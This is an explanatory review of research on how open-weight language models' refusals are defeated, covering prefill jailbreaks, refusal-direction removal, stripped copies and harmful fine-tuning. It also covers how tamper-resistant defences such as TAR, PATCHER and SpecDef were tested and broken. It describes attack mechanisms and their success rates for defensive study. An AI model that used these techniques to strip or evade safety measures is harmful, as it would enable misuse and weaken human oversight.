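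The testers ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's official online service and did not use the weights. Someone with a private copy can use the same attacks and also edit or retrain the model. According to *Security Stress Test*, the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI did not name the judge that scored the answers, and a stricter or more lenient one might have produced somewhat different success rates. But the rates were close to 100% for three unrelated attacks, so the overall result would change only if the judge were badly wrong.

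### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the spread of prefilling

Moonshot had more warning than DeepSeek, because NIST, the US standards agency, had published a joint UK and US evaluation in which the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards let it help develop software exploits. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot then cut hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot still relied on refusals for chemical and biological requests.

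In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested these refusals for FAR.AI in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When the testers wrote the opening of its answer, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of harmful requests, and this held across chemical, biological and cyber threats. The testers used the same short text every time, so an attacker who has it usually needs only one try.

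Kimi K3.1 Pro is not unusual in this. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) had tested 50 open-weight models in February. It used 23 kinds of prefill, with five versions of each, on 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. An answer counted as a success only if OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard rated its helpfulness at 0.8 or more out of 1 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard marked it as harmful.

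When attackers could try every prefill, their success rate approached 100% for nearly every model. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. GLM-4.7 had resisted refusal-direction removal, but the most effective single kind of prefill worked on 74% of requests, so resistance to one attack on refusals is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to another.

Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. In successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and some other models, the harmful instructions usually appeared in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. An online provider can hide the reasoning from the user, but anyone who runs a private copy can read it.

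The study also measured how prefilling affected the ability of three models. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next lost little or nothing on a mathematics test under most prefills. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b normally scored 96.2% and lost between 10 and 54 percentage points under nearly all the general prefills, because they made it skip its reasoning. A prefill written for that model reduced the loss to 4.8 points. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, and most of their requests called for general information and little reasoning. An attacker who needs help with a hard technical problem may lose more accuracy.

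### Attempts to make refusals deeper

If refusals fail because they depend on the first few words, a developer can train the model to refuse later in the answer too. Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat with 256 artificial examples, many of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. This training made the model much more resistant to attacks that don't change its weights.

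| Attack | Success on the original model | Success after deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 fragments | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling with 40 fragments | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for text that triggers compliance | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying how randomly the model picks its words | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Retraining made the model only slightly less useful. The original's answers were judged better than an older OpenAI model's 51.8% of the time, and the retrained version's 49.5% of the time. Adversarial fine-tuning still broke the retrained model's safeguards, though it did somewhat less damage in several cases.

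*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar improvement from training in stages. Across three models, the method suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly in total as a standard method, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th fragments. The models also resisted prefilling better.

Another defence uses the model's activations to detect a harmful answer after the model has begun writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that these activations distinguish harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is strongest at the special markers that normally open the assistant's turn, so the defence inserts one partway through the answer. This could help a company that runs the model for others, but an attacker with a private copy controls the program that would insert the marker and can leave that step out.

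Two of the newest models in the February study had become harder to attack with standard prefills, which suggests that developers have made some progress. Struppek and colleagues still needed only modest effort to write more effective ones. When they wrote the opening of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, they succeeded on only 25% of requests, even with every prefill available. They then made the model skip its reasoning, and success rose to at least 99%. General prefills failed on a quarter of requests to the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. A single prefill modelled on its own way of reasoning succeeded on 54.8%, against 32.4% for the best general one, and cutting the reasoning short raised the success rate to 83.8%.

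Developers can also try to protect refusals from changes to the weights. Hadetskyi and colleagues cite work in which training on longer, more detailed refusals made removing the refusal direction much less effective. Such training must withstand every form of tampering, because the attacker chooses which one to use.

### Copies that someone else has already stripped

A pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models were stripped models, ready-made copies from which other people had removed the refusals. Such copies are available on the same websites as the originals. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, according to an article by the organisation's director, Adam Hadley, in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating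 Terrorism Center.

Two models are too few to show how stripped copies behave in general. Hadley doesn't give compliance rates for the unmodified versions of the two models, so readers can't work out how much the stripping increased compliance. The pilot tested only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Each request was a single text message, with no jailbreak and no second try after a refusal, so the results for ordinary models are lower bounds on what an attacker could get from them.

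Making a stripped copy is also cheap. Besides the $5 estimate for refusal-direction removal, Hadley cites a 2023 experiment in which less than $200 of fine-tuning on one graphics card cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1%. He adds that people have stripped large open-weight models within days of their release.

### Does stripping damage the model?

Hadetskyi and colleagues found that removing refusals caused almost no loss in models' scores on a sample of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The biggest drop was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, for DeepSeek-V3, and no other model's score changed by more than 0.006. Yet this study is one of the two papers Hadley cites when he warns that removing refusals from the largest models often makes them perform worse.

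That average is weaker evidence than it looks that removing refusals leaves a model's abilities intact, because the fixed procedure left most refusals in place in many of the 24 models. A more complete edit could do damage that a light one doesn't. Kimi K2 is better evidence, since the edit removed a large share of its cybersecurity refusals and its exam score barely changed. Arditi and colleagues, whose edits removed most refusals, also found little damage. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

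Exams can miss changes in a model's judgement. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared the original and stripped versions of two mid-sized models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each version made 5,400 predictions about whether a Polish share price would rise or fall the following week. The original models never refused this task, so any difference had to be a side effect of the stripping. The stripped Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the stripped Qwen 7.4 points more often. Gemma became slightly less confident, while Qwen became more confident. Both still followed the instructions almost as well as before, and no version could predict the market.

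Fafuła, who works alone, tested two models on one kind of decision, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. The study also shows that a tester can easily mistake a packaging fault for damage from the stripping. An early pilot compared copies that different tools had compressed, and its main finding disappeared when Fafuła used uncompressed originals. In another run, the stripped Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła had to discard the results.

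Struppek and colleagues compared the answers of stripped models with those of the original models under prefilling. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged which answer was clearer, more complete and more thorough. For the two Qwen3-Next models, it rated the stripped version's answer higher in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases. For gpt-oss-120b, it rated the prefilled original's answer higher in 86.9% of cases. Stripping may have made gpt-oss's answers somewhat worse, but an attacker can avoid that by prefilling the original instead.

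The evidence so far suggests side effects that could matter to a company deploying a model stripped of its refusal training as an agent, but not a loss of ability that would deter an attacker. Multiple-choice and short-answer tests can't rule out greater damage on long projects, where small errors accumulate.

### What refusals still prevent

Refusal training is most useful with people who don't try to get around it. A refusal can stop someone who asks for help with an attack on impulse, at least for the moment. It can also protect someone who doesn't realise that a request is dangerous, such as a person asking how to combine two cleaning products that give off toxic gas when mixed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost all harmful requests that were made directly.

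The protection is less even across models and subjects. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose was research instead of harm and the technical content was unchanged, so a casual user can get past many refusals by lying about their purpose.

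Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on harmless summaries of conversations, as a business might, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they used a training method that restricts how much the first few words of an answer can change, the share rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well. After deliberately harmful fine-tuning, the model answered 4.6% of harmful requests with this method and 88.9% without it. The method works only if whoever does the fine-tuning chooses to use it, so it suits companies that adapt a model in good faith or offer fine-tuning as a service.

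Hardware is the remaining obstacle for someone who knows that stripped copies exist. Hadley points out that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is too large for an individual to run at home. But if anyone with enough processors offers a stripped copy as an online service, other people will need only an account to use it.

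## Training a model to resist fine-tuning: TAR and its successors

A few steps of fine-tuning undo ordinary refusal training. Each step usually uses gradient descent, which shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training examples. Tamper-resistant training is meant to produce a model that behaves normally in everyday use but that these steps move only slightly toward harmful behavior.

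### How TAR rehearses the attack

The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for an attacker who can change the weights freely but has limited compute, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. The compute is assumed to be limited because an attacker with enough for a large part of the original pretraining could train their own model without safeguards. TAR is not designed to stop jailbreak prompts.

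TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. To restrict knowledge, the researchers used a form of unlearning that gives each text fragment a fixed random pattern and trains the model's activations on hazardous text to match these patterns. This first safeguard doesn't need to survive fine-tuning. The second stage then repeats the following procedure, 750 times in the knowledge experiments:

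1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the safeguard still works in the attacked copy, using hazardous text that the simulated attack didn't train on.
3. Work out which change to the attacked copy would improve that result, and apply the same change to the original weights.
4. Adjust the original weights in the same update to preserve ordinary ability.

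The 64 attack steps are the inner loop, and the repeated updates to the original weights are the outer loop. Applying the attacked copy's correction to the original is an approximation. An exact calculation would trace how every original weight influenced the outcome through all 64 steps, which would take too much computation for a model with billions of weights.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

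λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over several kinds of attack. L_TR is low if the safeguard survived. L_retain is low if the model predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text stay close to what they were before this stage. The two λ values weight the two goals.

A model with a single weight shows how the loops interact. Suppose the model performs the harmful skill perfectly at a weight of 10, the current weight is 0, and each attack step closes 10% of the remaining distance. A simulated three-step attack moves the copy to 1, 1.9 and then 2.71. The defender wants the attacked copy to end up farther from 10, so the outer loop moves the original weight in the other direction, say to −0.73. The next three-step attack reaches only 2.18. Further updates would keep pushing the weight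 away from 10, but L_retain pulls it back toward 0, where the model is useful.

In this example, distance alone is a weak defence. Each attack step covers a fixed share of the remaining distance, so moving the start to −0.73 adds less than one step to the attack. TAR therefore searches for a region where the attacker's steps stop helping.

This depends heavily on the choice of L_TR. An earlier method tried to maximise the attacker's loss, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that the loss shot up in the first few steps of an attack and soon fell back. TAR instead maximises entropy, which is highest when the model assigns equal probability to every possible next fragment of text. Llama 3, the model in their experiments, chooses among 128,256 fragments, so equal probabilities give a loss of about ln(128,256), or 11.8. In one attack of 1,000 steps on a TAR model, the attacker's loss never fell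 below 7. The same attack took under 20 steps to bring the loss down to the range where knowledge returns when the model was protected only by an existing unlearning method.

When the goal is to protect refusals, L_TR instead measures whether the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

### What TAR withstood

Tamirisa and colleagues made three protected versions of Llama 3 8B, each covering one subject. They tried 26 attacks on the biology version and 24 on each of the others, normally for 500 steps. The attacks differed in training text, step size and schedule, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights), and whether they changed all the weights or trained a small add-on. The researchers ran each attack three times and tested the resulting models on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

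| Subject | No safeguard | WMDP's own unlearning method, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

The scores after attacks are averages over all attacks, but an attacker can use whichever one works best. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the TAR model at 24% to 30%, close to guessing, while the other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%. The two most successful trained a small add-on, a common way to fine-tune with little compute, and reached 62% and 68%, against about 70% for the unprotected model. The average was 35.2%, but an attacker who tried all 26 would have recovered nearly all of the unprotected model's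 score. The protection was more consistent in chemistry and computer security, where no attack got past 38%.

TAR's resistance also depends heavily on which attacks are simulated during training. An early version failed against attacks that combined fine-tuning on harmless text with fine-tuning on hazardous text. Two such attacks restored the biology score to an average of 58.7%. When the researchers added a short attack of this type to the simulations, that average fell to 29.7%. They consider this evidence that developers can patch individual weaknesses. But after release, an attacker can look for a weakness the developer didn't think of.

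TAR lowered general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points on average, and the loss grows with the emphasis on resistance. With L_TR at a quarter of its final weight, the biology model scored 62.5% on general knowledge instead of 54.7%, but its average hazardous-knowledge score after attacks rose from 35.2% to 39.9%. Fine-tuning the biology model on economics texts still worked, raising its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP score by only two points, to 30.1%. However, the attacks that failed to restore hazardous knowledge also left the model with poor general ability. This hinders attackers, but it could also happen to a legitimate user whose data includes some text on the restricted subject.

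TAR did much less for refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks with 541 examples of harmful compliance, jailbreaks succeeded on 63.9% of requests on average, against 72.5% for the same model with its ordinary refusal training. But TAR made the model easier to jailbreak before any tampering, raising the success rate from 14.7% to 31.4%. It also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

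### Small changes that overturned the results

The first version of the TAR paper, released in 2024, reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and tests against 28 attacks, according to Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The 2025 conference version claims resistance to only "hundreds" of steps.

Qi and colleagues examined TAR and an older defence called RepNoise, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions resemble random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. Both defences came with a clear description of the attacker they were meant to stop, and Qi and colleagues mostly kept to those limits. They tested the models that the developers had released, including a newer TAR model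 that its developers asked them to use. They found that each of the following changes could make the results drastically worse:

- Shuffling the attacker's training examples. The original RepNoise test always used the same order. Qi and colleagues kept the model, settings, code and data, turned shuffling on, and ran each attack five times. Both RepNoise and TAR failed in some of the runs.
- Running the same attack with a different implementation of the fine-tuning software.
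- Slightly changing the attack's settings. For TAR, the researchers added two attacks to four from the original study, all 1,000 steps long. One of the new attacks trained only on biology texts that TAR was supposed to leave the model able to understand.
- Making a small change to the template that presents the test questions to the model.

An attacker with unlimited attempts can repeat a fine-tuning run with the examples in a different random order each time. If the run succeeds with 20% of orders, ten runs give an 89% chance of at least one success. An average over several runs can therefore look reassuring even though the safeguard will almost certainly fail against this attacker. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), an MIT master's thesis, reported similar inconsistency. Models with TAR were more resistant than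 models with no safeguard, but the same attack could succeed from one random starting condition and fail from another.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced two of the problems to mistakes in their own work. The dialogues they used to preserve ordinary ability contained a lot of the hazardous material that the model was supposed to forget, which left it open to attacks through the prompt. They cleaned the data and trained new models, which no longer had that weakness. They also found that a widely used software library had been replacing their random seeds, which determine how a program shuffles data, with a default value, so the attacks in their tests had presented the examples in orders already used in TAR's training. With the seeds corrected, resistance was consistent for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, but by 1,000 steps it varied with the order of the examples.

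The second mistake made a defence look stronger in a test that seemed thorough, because all 28 attacks shared a hidden feature that a real attacker's software might not have. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers make narrower claims, and they compare this with the way laboratories certify safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or a longer attempt. The comparison is imperfect because a burglar has to work on the actual safe, whereas someone with a copy of a model can make more copies and start again whenever an attempt goes wrong.

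### Models that break when trained on harm

A defender can also try to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model. Henderson and colleagues proposed such "self-destructing models" in 2023. Working with small language models, they simulated the attacker's training and tried to keep the attacker's loss as high as possible. They counted a collapse of the model as a success for the defender. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that the method's effect was short-lived.

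SEAM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds such a collapse into the weights more directly. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe how it works. Let g be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and r the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. Each gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. SEAM's self-destructive loss is the cosine of the angle between them:

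L_SD = (g · r) / (|g| × |r|).

This is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Training pushes it toward −1. An attacker who takes a small step of size η to reduce the harmful loss changes the ordinary loss by about

−η × (g · r) = −η × |g| × |r| × L_SD.

When L_SD is negative, this change is positive, so the ordinary loss goes up. Suppose both gradients have length 1, L_SD is −0.8 and η is 0.1. The attacker's step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.08, so the model gets better at harmful answers and worse at nearly everything else. SEAM combines L_SD with an unlearning loss, which moves the model away from harmful answers, and with training on refusals. Wang and colleagues found that training on refusals kept the model more stable than training on ordinary text.

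The formula describes one small step from the released weights. The gradients change as the weights move, so they may not stay opposed. The formula also assumes that the attacker trains on harmful text alone. If the attacker gives ordinary text equal weight in this example, the combined step changes each loss by about −0.1 × (1 − 0.8), or −0.02. Both losses then fall, but at a fifth of the speed. Only exactly opposed gradients of equal length would cancel out. The loss thus makes harmful fine-tuning slower and easier to get wrong. A careless attacker may ruin a copy of the model, but can start over from the original file.

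TAR and SEAM can protect a model's refusals without removing what it knows. Kuo and colleagues used refusal-direction removal and prefilling to get harmful answers from models trained with each method, without any fine-tuning. In response, they developed abliteration-resistant tuning, which includes refusal-direction removal among the attacks used during training. Adding it to existing defences reduced the success rates of the two attacks, used separately or together, by 10% to 20%.

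### Rehearsing longer attacks

TAR trains a model against simulated attacks of 64 steps, but a real attacker may take thousands. Simulating longer attacks takes a lot of compute because TAR runs new ones for every update to the defended model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which needs less compute because it uses each simulated attack many times.

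PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in each weight. This list of changes is the attack vector, δ. For the next 1,000 updates, the method trains the model to refuse harmful requests both with its current weights θ and with the attack vector added to them:

L_def = α × L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L_safe(θ).

L_safe is the loss on examples of safe answers, and α sets the balance between the attacked and the unattacked model. The researchers set α to 0.5. They repeated the cycle 15 times, so 15,000 updates required only 4,500 steps of simulated attack, compared with 4.5 million if they had run a new attack for each update. The whole procedure took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

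The paper supports this design with two mathematical results about the direction in which the defender updates the weights. The ideal direction is the one that would most improve safety after the real attack. If the real attack lasts T_test steps and the simulated one a smaller number, T_train, then the relative error in the defender's estimate of that direction is at most about

η × [M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train)].

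Here η is the size of a training step, M₋ and M₊ limit how sharply the losses on harmful and safe examples curve, and G limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. The second term shrinks to zero as the rehearsal approaches the length of the real attack. Using an attack vector for k updates adds a term proportional to η² × k, which is small if η is small and k isn't too large.

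The first term keeps growing with the length of the real attack, even when the rehearsal matches it exactly. The proof also assumes that the attacker uses the defender's own harmful examples and step size. Under these conditions, it shows that longer rehearsals should give the defender better guidance, but not that any attack will fail.

The researchers tested PATCHER mainly on the small model Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a 2,000-step fine-tuning attack that changed all the weights. The attacker's data mixed 200 harmful examples with 800 mathematics problems. On the AdvBench collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 56.0% with ordinary safety training and 18.2% with PATCHER. TAR did worse than ordinary training in this comparison. PATCHER's advantage was smaller on larger models. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the rate from 56.2% to 33.1% on Qwen3 4B and from 90.7% to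 56.4% on Llama 3 8B. The advantage also depended on the attacker's data. When the harmful examples came from a different collection, Toxic-DPO, the rate for Qwen2.5 1.5B was 76.1% with ordinary training and 71.4% with PATCHER.

The main result also depends on which model judges the answers. With Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as judge, PATCHER lowered the attack success rate from about 51% to 21%, averaged over three collections of requests, a relative reduction of nearly 60%. When the researchers repeated the scoring with four other models, PATCHER still lowered the rate each time, but only by 22% to 27%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, the rate fell from 21.6% to 16.9%. A student who checked a sample by hand agreed fairly well with Qwen3-Max, which gives some reason to trust the larger figure, but one person's labels are weak evidence for preferring Qwen3-Max to four other judges.

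The researchers are more candid than most about attackers who adapt. When only the optimiser changed, the overall success rate against PATCHER ranged from 4.0% to 44.9%. Training the model to prefer harmful answers to its own refusals brought success above 40%, and training a small add-on with larger steps brought it above 60%. The researchers suggest adding such variations to the simulated attacks, as Tamirisa and colleagues did when they patched TAR, but that again covers only the variations a developer thinks of.

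### Making the attacker's steps too small to matter

TAR and PATCHER are tested against lists of attacks, but neither has a proof that an attack must take at least a certain number of steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tried to provide such a proof in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). Rosati had also led the development of RepNoise, one of the defences that Qi and colleagues broke.

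This approach relies on curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Gradient descent is slow when the loss is shaped like a valley with very steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Long steps overshoot the bottom and land higher on the opposite wall each time, while short steps make little progress along the floor. If the greatest curvature is 10,000, the step size has to stay below 2/10,000, or 0.0002. In a direction with a curvature of 1, each step then covers at most 0.02% of the remaining distance, and getting halfway takes about 3,500 steps. Without the steep direction, a single step could cover the whole distance.

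Rosati and colleagues create steep directions without changing the model's answers. Suppose a small part of a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and both equal 1. Replacing them with a = 10,000 and b = 0.0001 leaves the output the same, but now increasing b by 0.0001 doubles it, so training with normal-sized steps becomes unstable.

Spectral Deformation (SpecDef) works on the matrices, or large grids of weights, that make up most of a language model. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a large number, then inserts an extra layer after each matrix to cancel the effect. Treating ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes under 15 seconds and needs no training.

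The researchers proved that the greatest curvature of the loss is at least

σ_A × σ_W × σ_C × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂,

where σ_W is the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix W. The other factors depend on the rest of the network and on how well its directions line up with those of W. If they are above zero, the developer can make the curvature as large as desired by increasing σ_W. Combined with standard results on gradient descent, this gives the kind of guarantee that earlier defences lacked. It applies to someone who fine-tunes the model in the usual way and leaves its structure alone.

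The experimental results match the theory. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned version of Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous biology text. Without SpecDef, the model scored over 60% on the biology part of WMDP after 20 to 120 steps, depending on the step size. A TAR model reached that level in 66 to 126 steps at all but the smallest step size. When SpecDef multiplied 25 singular values in each of five layers by 10,000, every run ruined the model within about 10 to 20 steps and left its score near or below chance. Three optimisers designed to handle difficult curvature also failed once the multiplier was large enough. Before the attack, the SpecDef model's scores on general tests were within one percentage point of the original model's, even with a multiplier of a billion.

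SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, however, including legitimate uses such as adapting a model to a hospital's records. The researchers suggest that future versions could slow only some kinds of training, but they haven't built one. Multipliers that are too small can speed up an attack, because larger gradients help the attacker as long as the steps don't overshoot.

### What an informed attacker pays

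Rosati and colleagues then proved that someone who understands the method can undo it. In the small example, the attacker can replace 10,000 and 0.0001 with their product, 1. They acknowledge that merging SpecDef's extra layers with their neighbours removes the defence in the same way. Because a developer might find a way to disguise the layers, the researchers also looked for an attack that works regardless of how the large values were produced.

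This attack replaces each affected layer with several layers that share the stretching. If the largest singular value in a model with n layers is M, the attacker can reduce it to the k-th root of M by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers. A value of one million becomes 1,000 when split across two layers and 100 when split across three. The developer can respond with a larger multiplier, but the number of layers the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the multiplier. In a test on a single layer, one extra layer restored normal training against a multiplier of 100,000, and three extra layers restored it against a multiplier of one billion.

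Undoing the defence takes more memory and computation when it covers the whole model. The researchers applied SpecDef to every layer of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters whose refusals normally disappear within 10 steps of fine-tuning. The attacker had to make the model about four times larger when the defence used a multiplier of 100,000, and ten times larger when it used 10 million. With the larger multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A home computer with a good graphics card could still handle that load. For a model with a trillion parameters, a tenfold increase in size would be a serious obstacle to a small group, but much less of one to a government.

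A further theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef. Under common assumptions about how neural networks are built, a developer can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, and the attack reverses those changes. Rosati and colleagues conclude that no defence based on slowing training can guarantee security against a capable attacker.

That conclusion is broader than the theorem, which covers only defences that work through high curvature. A developer could also slow an attack by starting the model far from any harmful solution, or on a high plateau of the loss that gradient descent can't escape. The paper rejects the first option because fine-tuning usually needs to move the weights only a short distance, and the second because such plateaus are rare, hard to find and possible to escape with random steps. These are good reasons, but they rest on earlier experiments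 and on theory about typical networks, so they don't prove that a method like TAR could never find a lasting plateau. The argument also covers only the speed of training, not how much an attacker would have to teach a model that had never learned the subject.

Rosati and colleagues still think slowing fine-tuning is useful when nobody intends harm. For example, it could keep a company from accidentally removing a model's refusals while adapting it. For security against determined attackers, they suggest looking outside the training process, at encryption or hardware that can verify what it is running.

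## Independent tests of tamper-resistant models

Developers usually choose the attacks used to test their own defences. Since 2024, other researchers have taken the published models, or rebuilt the defences from their descriptions, and attacked them in ways the developers hadn't planned for. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compare such tests to the safety margin of a building, which engineers design to carry several times its intended load. Unplanned attacks are not unusual for an open-weight model, because anyone with a copy can attempt them.

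### TamperBench: 21 models and nine attacks

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because earlier defences had each come with their own attacks and scoring, which made them impossible to compare. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Some were raw models and some were ordinary assistants. Five were copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct with a published defence already built in. The nine attacks were:

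- fine-tuning on harmless book text, in two versions, to imitate accidental damage
- fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers, in two versions, one of which changes all the weights while the other trains a small add-on
- the same kind of harmful training in French
- jailbreak-tuning, in three versions, which trains the model to comply when a request comes with a certain style of jailbreak
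- an attack that leaves the weights alone and adjusts the numbers into which the model converts a prompt

Fine-tuning often fails with one group of settings and works with another, so the researchers ran 40 trials for each combination of model and fine-tuning attack. A program used the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. The researchers kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score among those in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten options per question. Even if settings were chosen at random and only one group in 20 worked, 40 trials would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that works.

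Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74 out of 1. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defence, the worst case was between 0.86 and 0.90. One version of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84, but other attacks scored nearly as high. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 or 0.81, and the weakest of the six malicious fine-tuning attacks averaged 0.76. The attack that altered the prompt's numerical representation did less harm to the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The researchers tested it with only one group of settings because it was too resource-intensive to repeat 40 times, and searching for better settings might have made it stronger.

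Ordinary safety training made no consistent difference to scores after tampering. Qwen3 4B averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks and its base model averaged 0.84, but the Llama assistants scored higher than their base models. After tampering, the Llama assistants refused about as often as the base models and wrote better answers when they complied.

In a smaller trial with 64 harmful examples, larger models were no safer. The same type of attack reached 0.86 on Qwen3 32B and 0.93 on Llama 3 70B Instruct, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 on their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

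### Why the cap on lost ability matters

StrongREJECT rates whether an answer is specific and convincing, but a badly damaged model can sometimes write specific, convincing answers that are wrong. Searching only for the highest score may therefore select a model that is useless to an attacker. When Hossain and colleagues removed the cap, their search on Qwen3 8B selected a version whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

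The 10% cap is an assumption about how much damage an attacker would accept. Raising it to 20% produced even higher StrongREJECT scores, especially for two of the small Qwen models. MMLU-Pro is also only a proxy for general ability. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases. Scores on a test of biology research skills didn't track MMLU-Pro scores at all, so a model can stay under the cap and still get worse at laboratory questions.

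A low score after an attack can also come from a weak model rather than a strong safeguard. The raw Qwen3 0.6B averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks and the raw Qwen3 8B averaged 0.84. They refused almost equally often, but the smaller model gave vaguer and less convincing answers.

### How the defences did

TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, did best of the five ready-made defences. It lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76, and the attacked model still refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% without the defence. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. Some of this gap was due to formatting, since 22% of the TAR model's responses contained no answer letter, but its score rose only to 0.24 when a judge model looked for the intended answer instead. Because the cap is relative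 to each model's own score before the attack, an attack on the TAR model could stay within it and still leave the attacker with a very poor assistant.

The size of TAR's benefit depends on which program does the scoring. With a second scoring program, TAR's average score after malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. TAR may therefore protect refusals better than the worst-case figure suggests, but few people would want to use the TAR model.

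Hossain and colleagues singled out Triplet, now called CRL, as a leading defence in an earlier abstract, but they do not make that claim in the current version. CRL reduced the average harm after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average under malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it.

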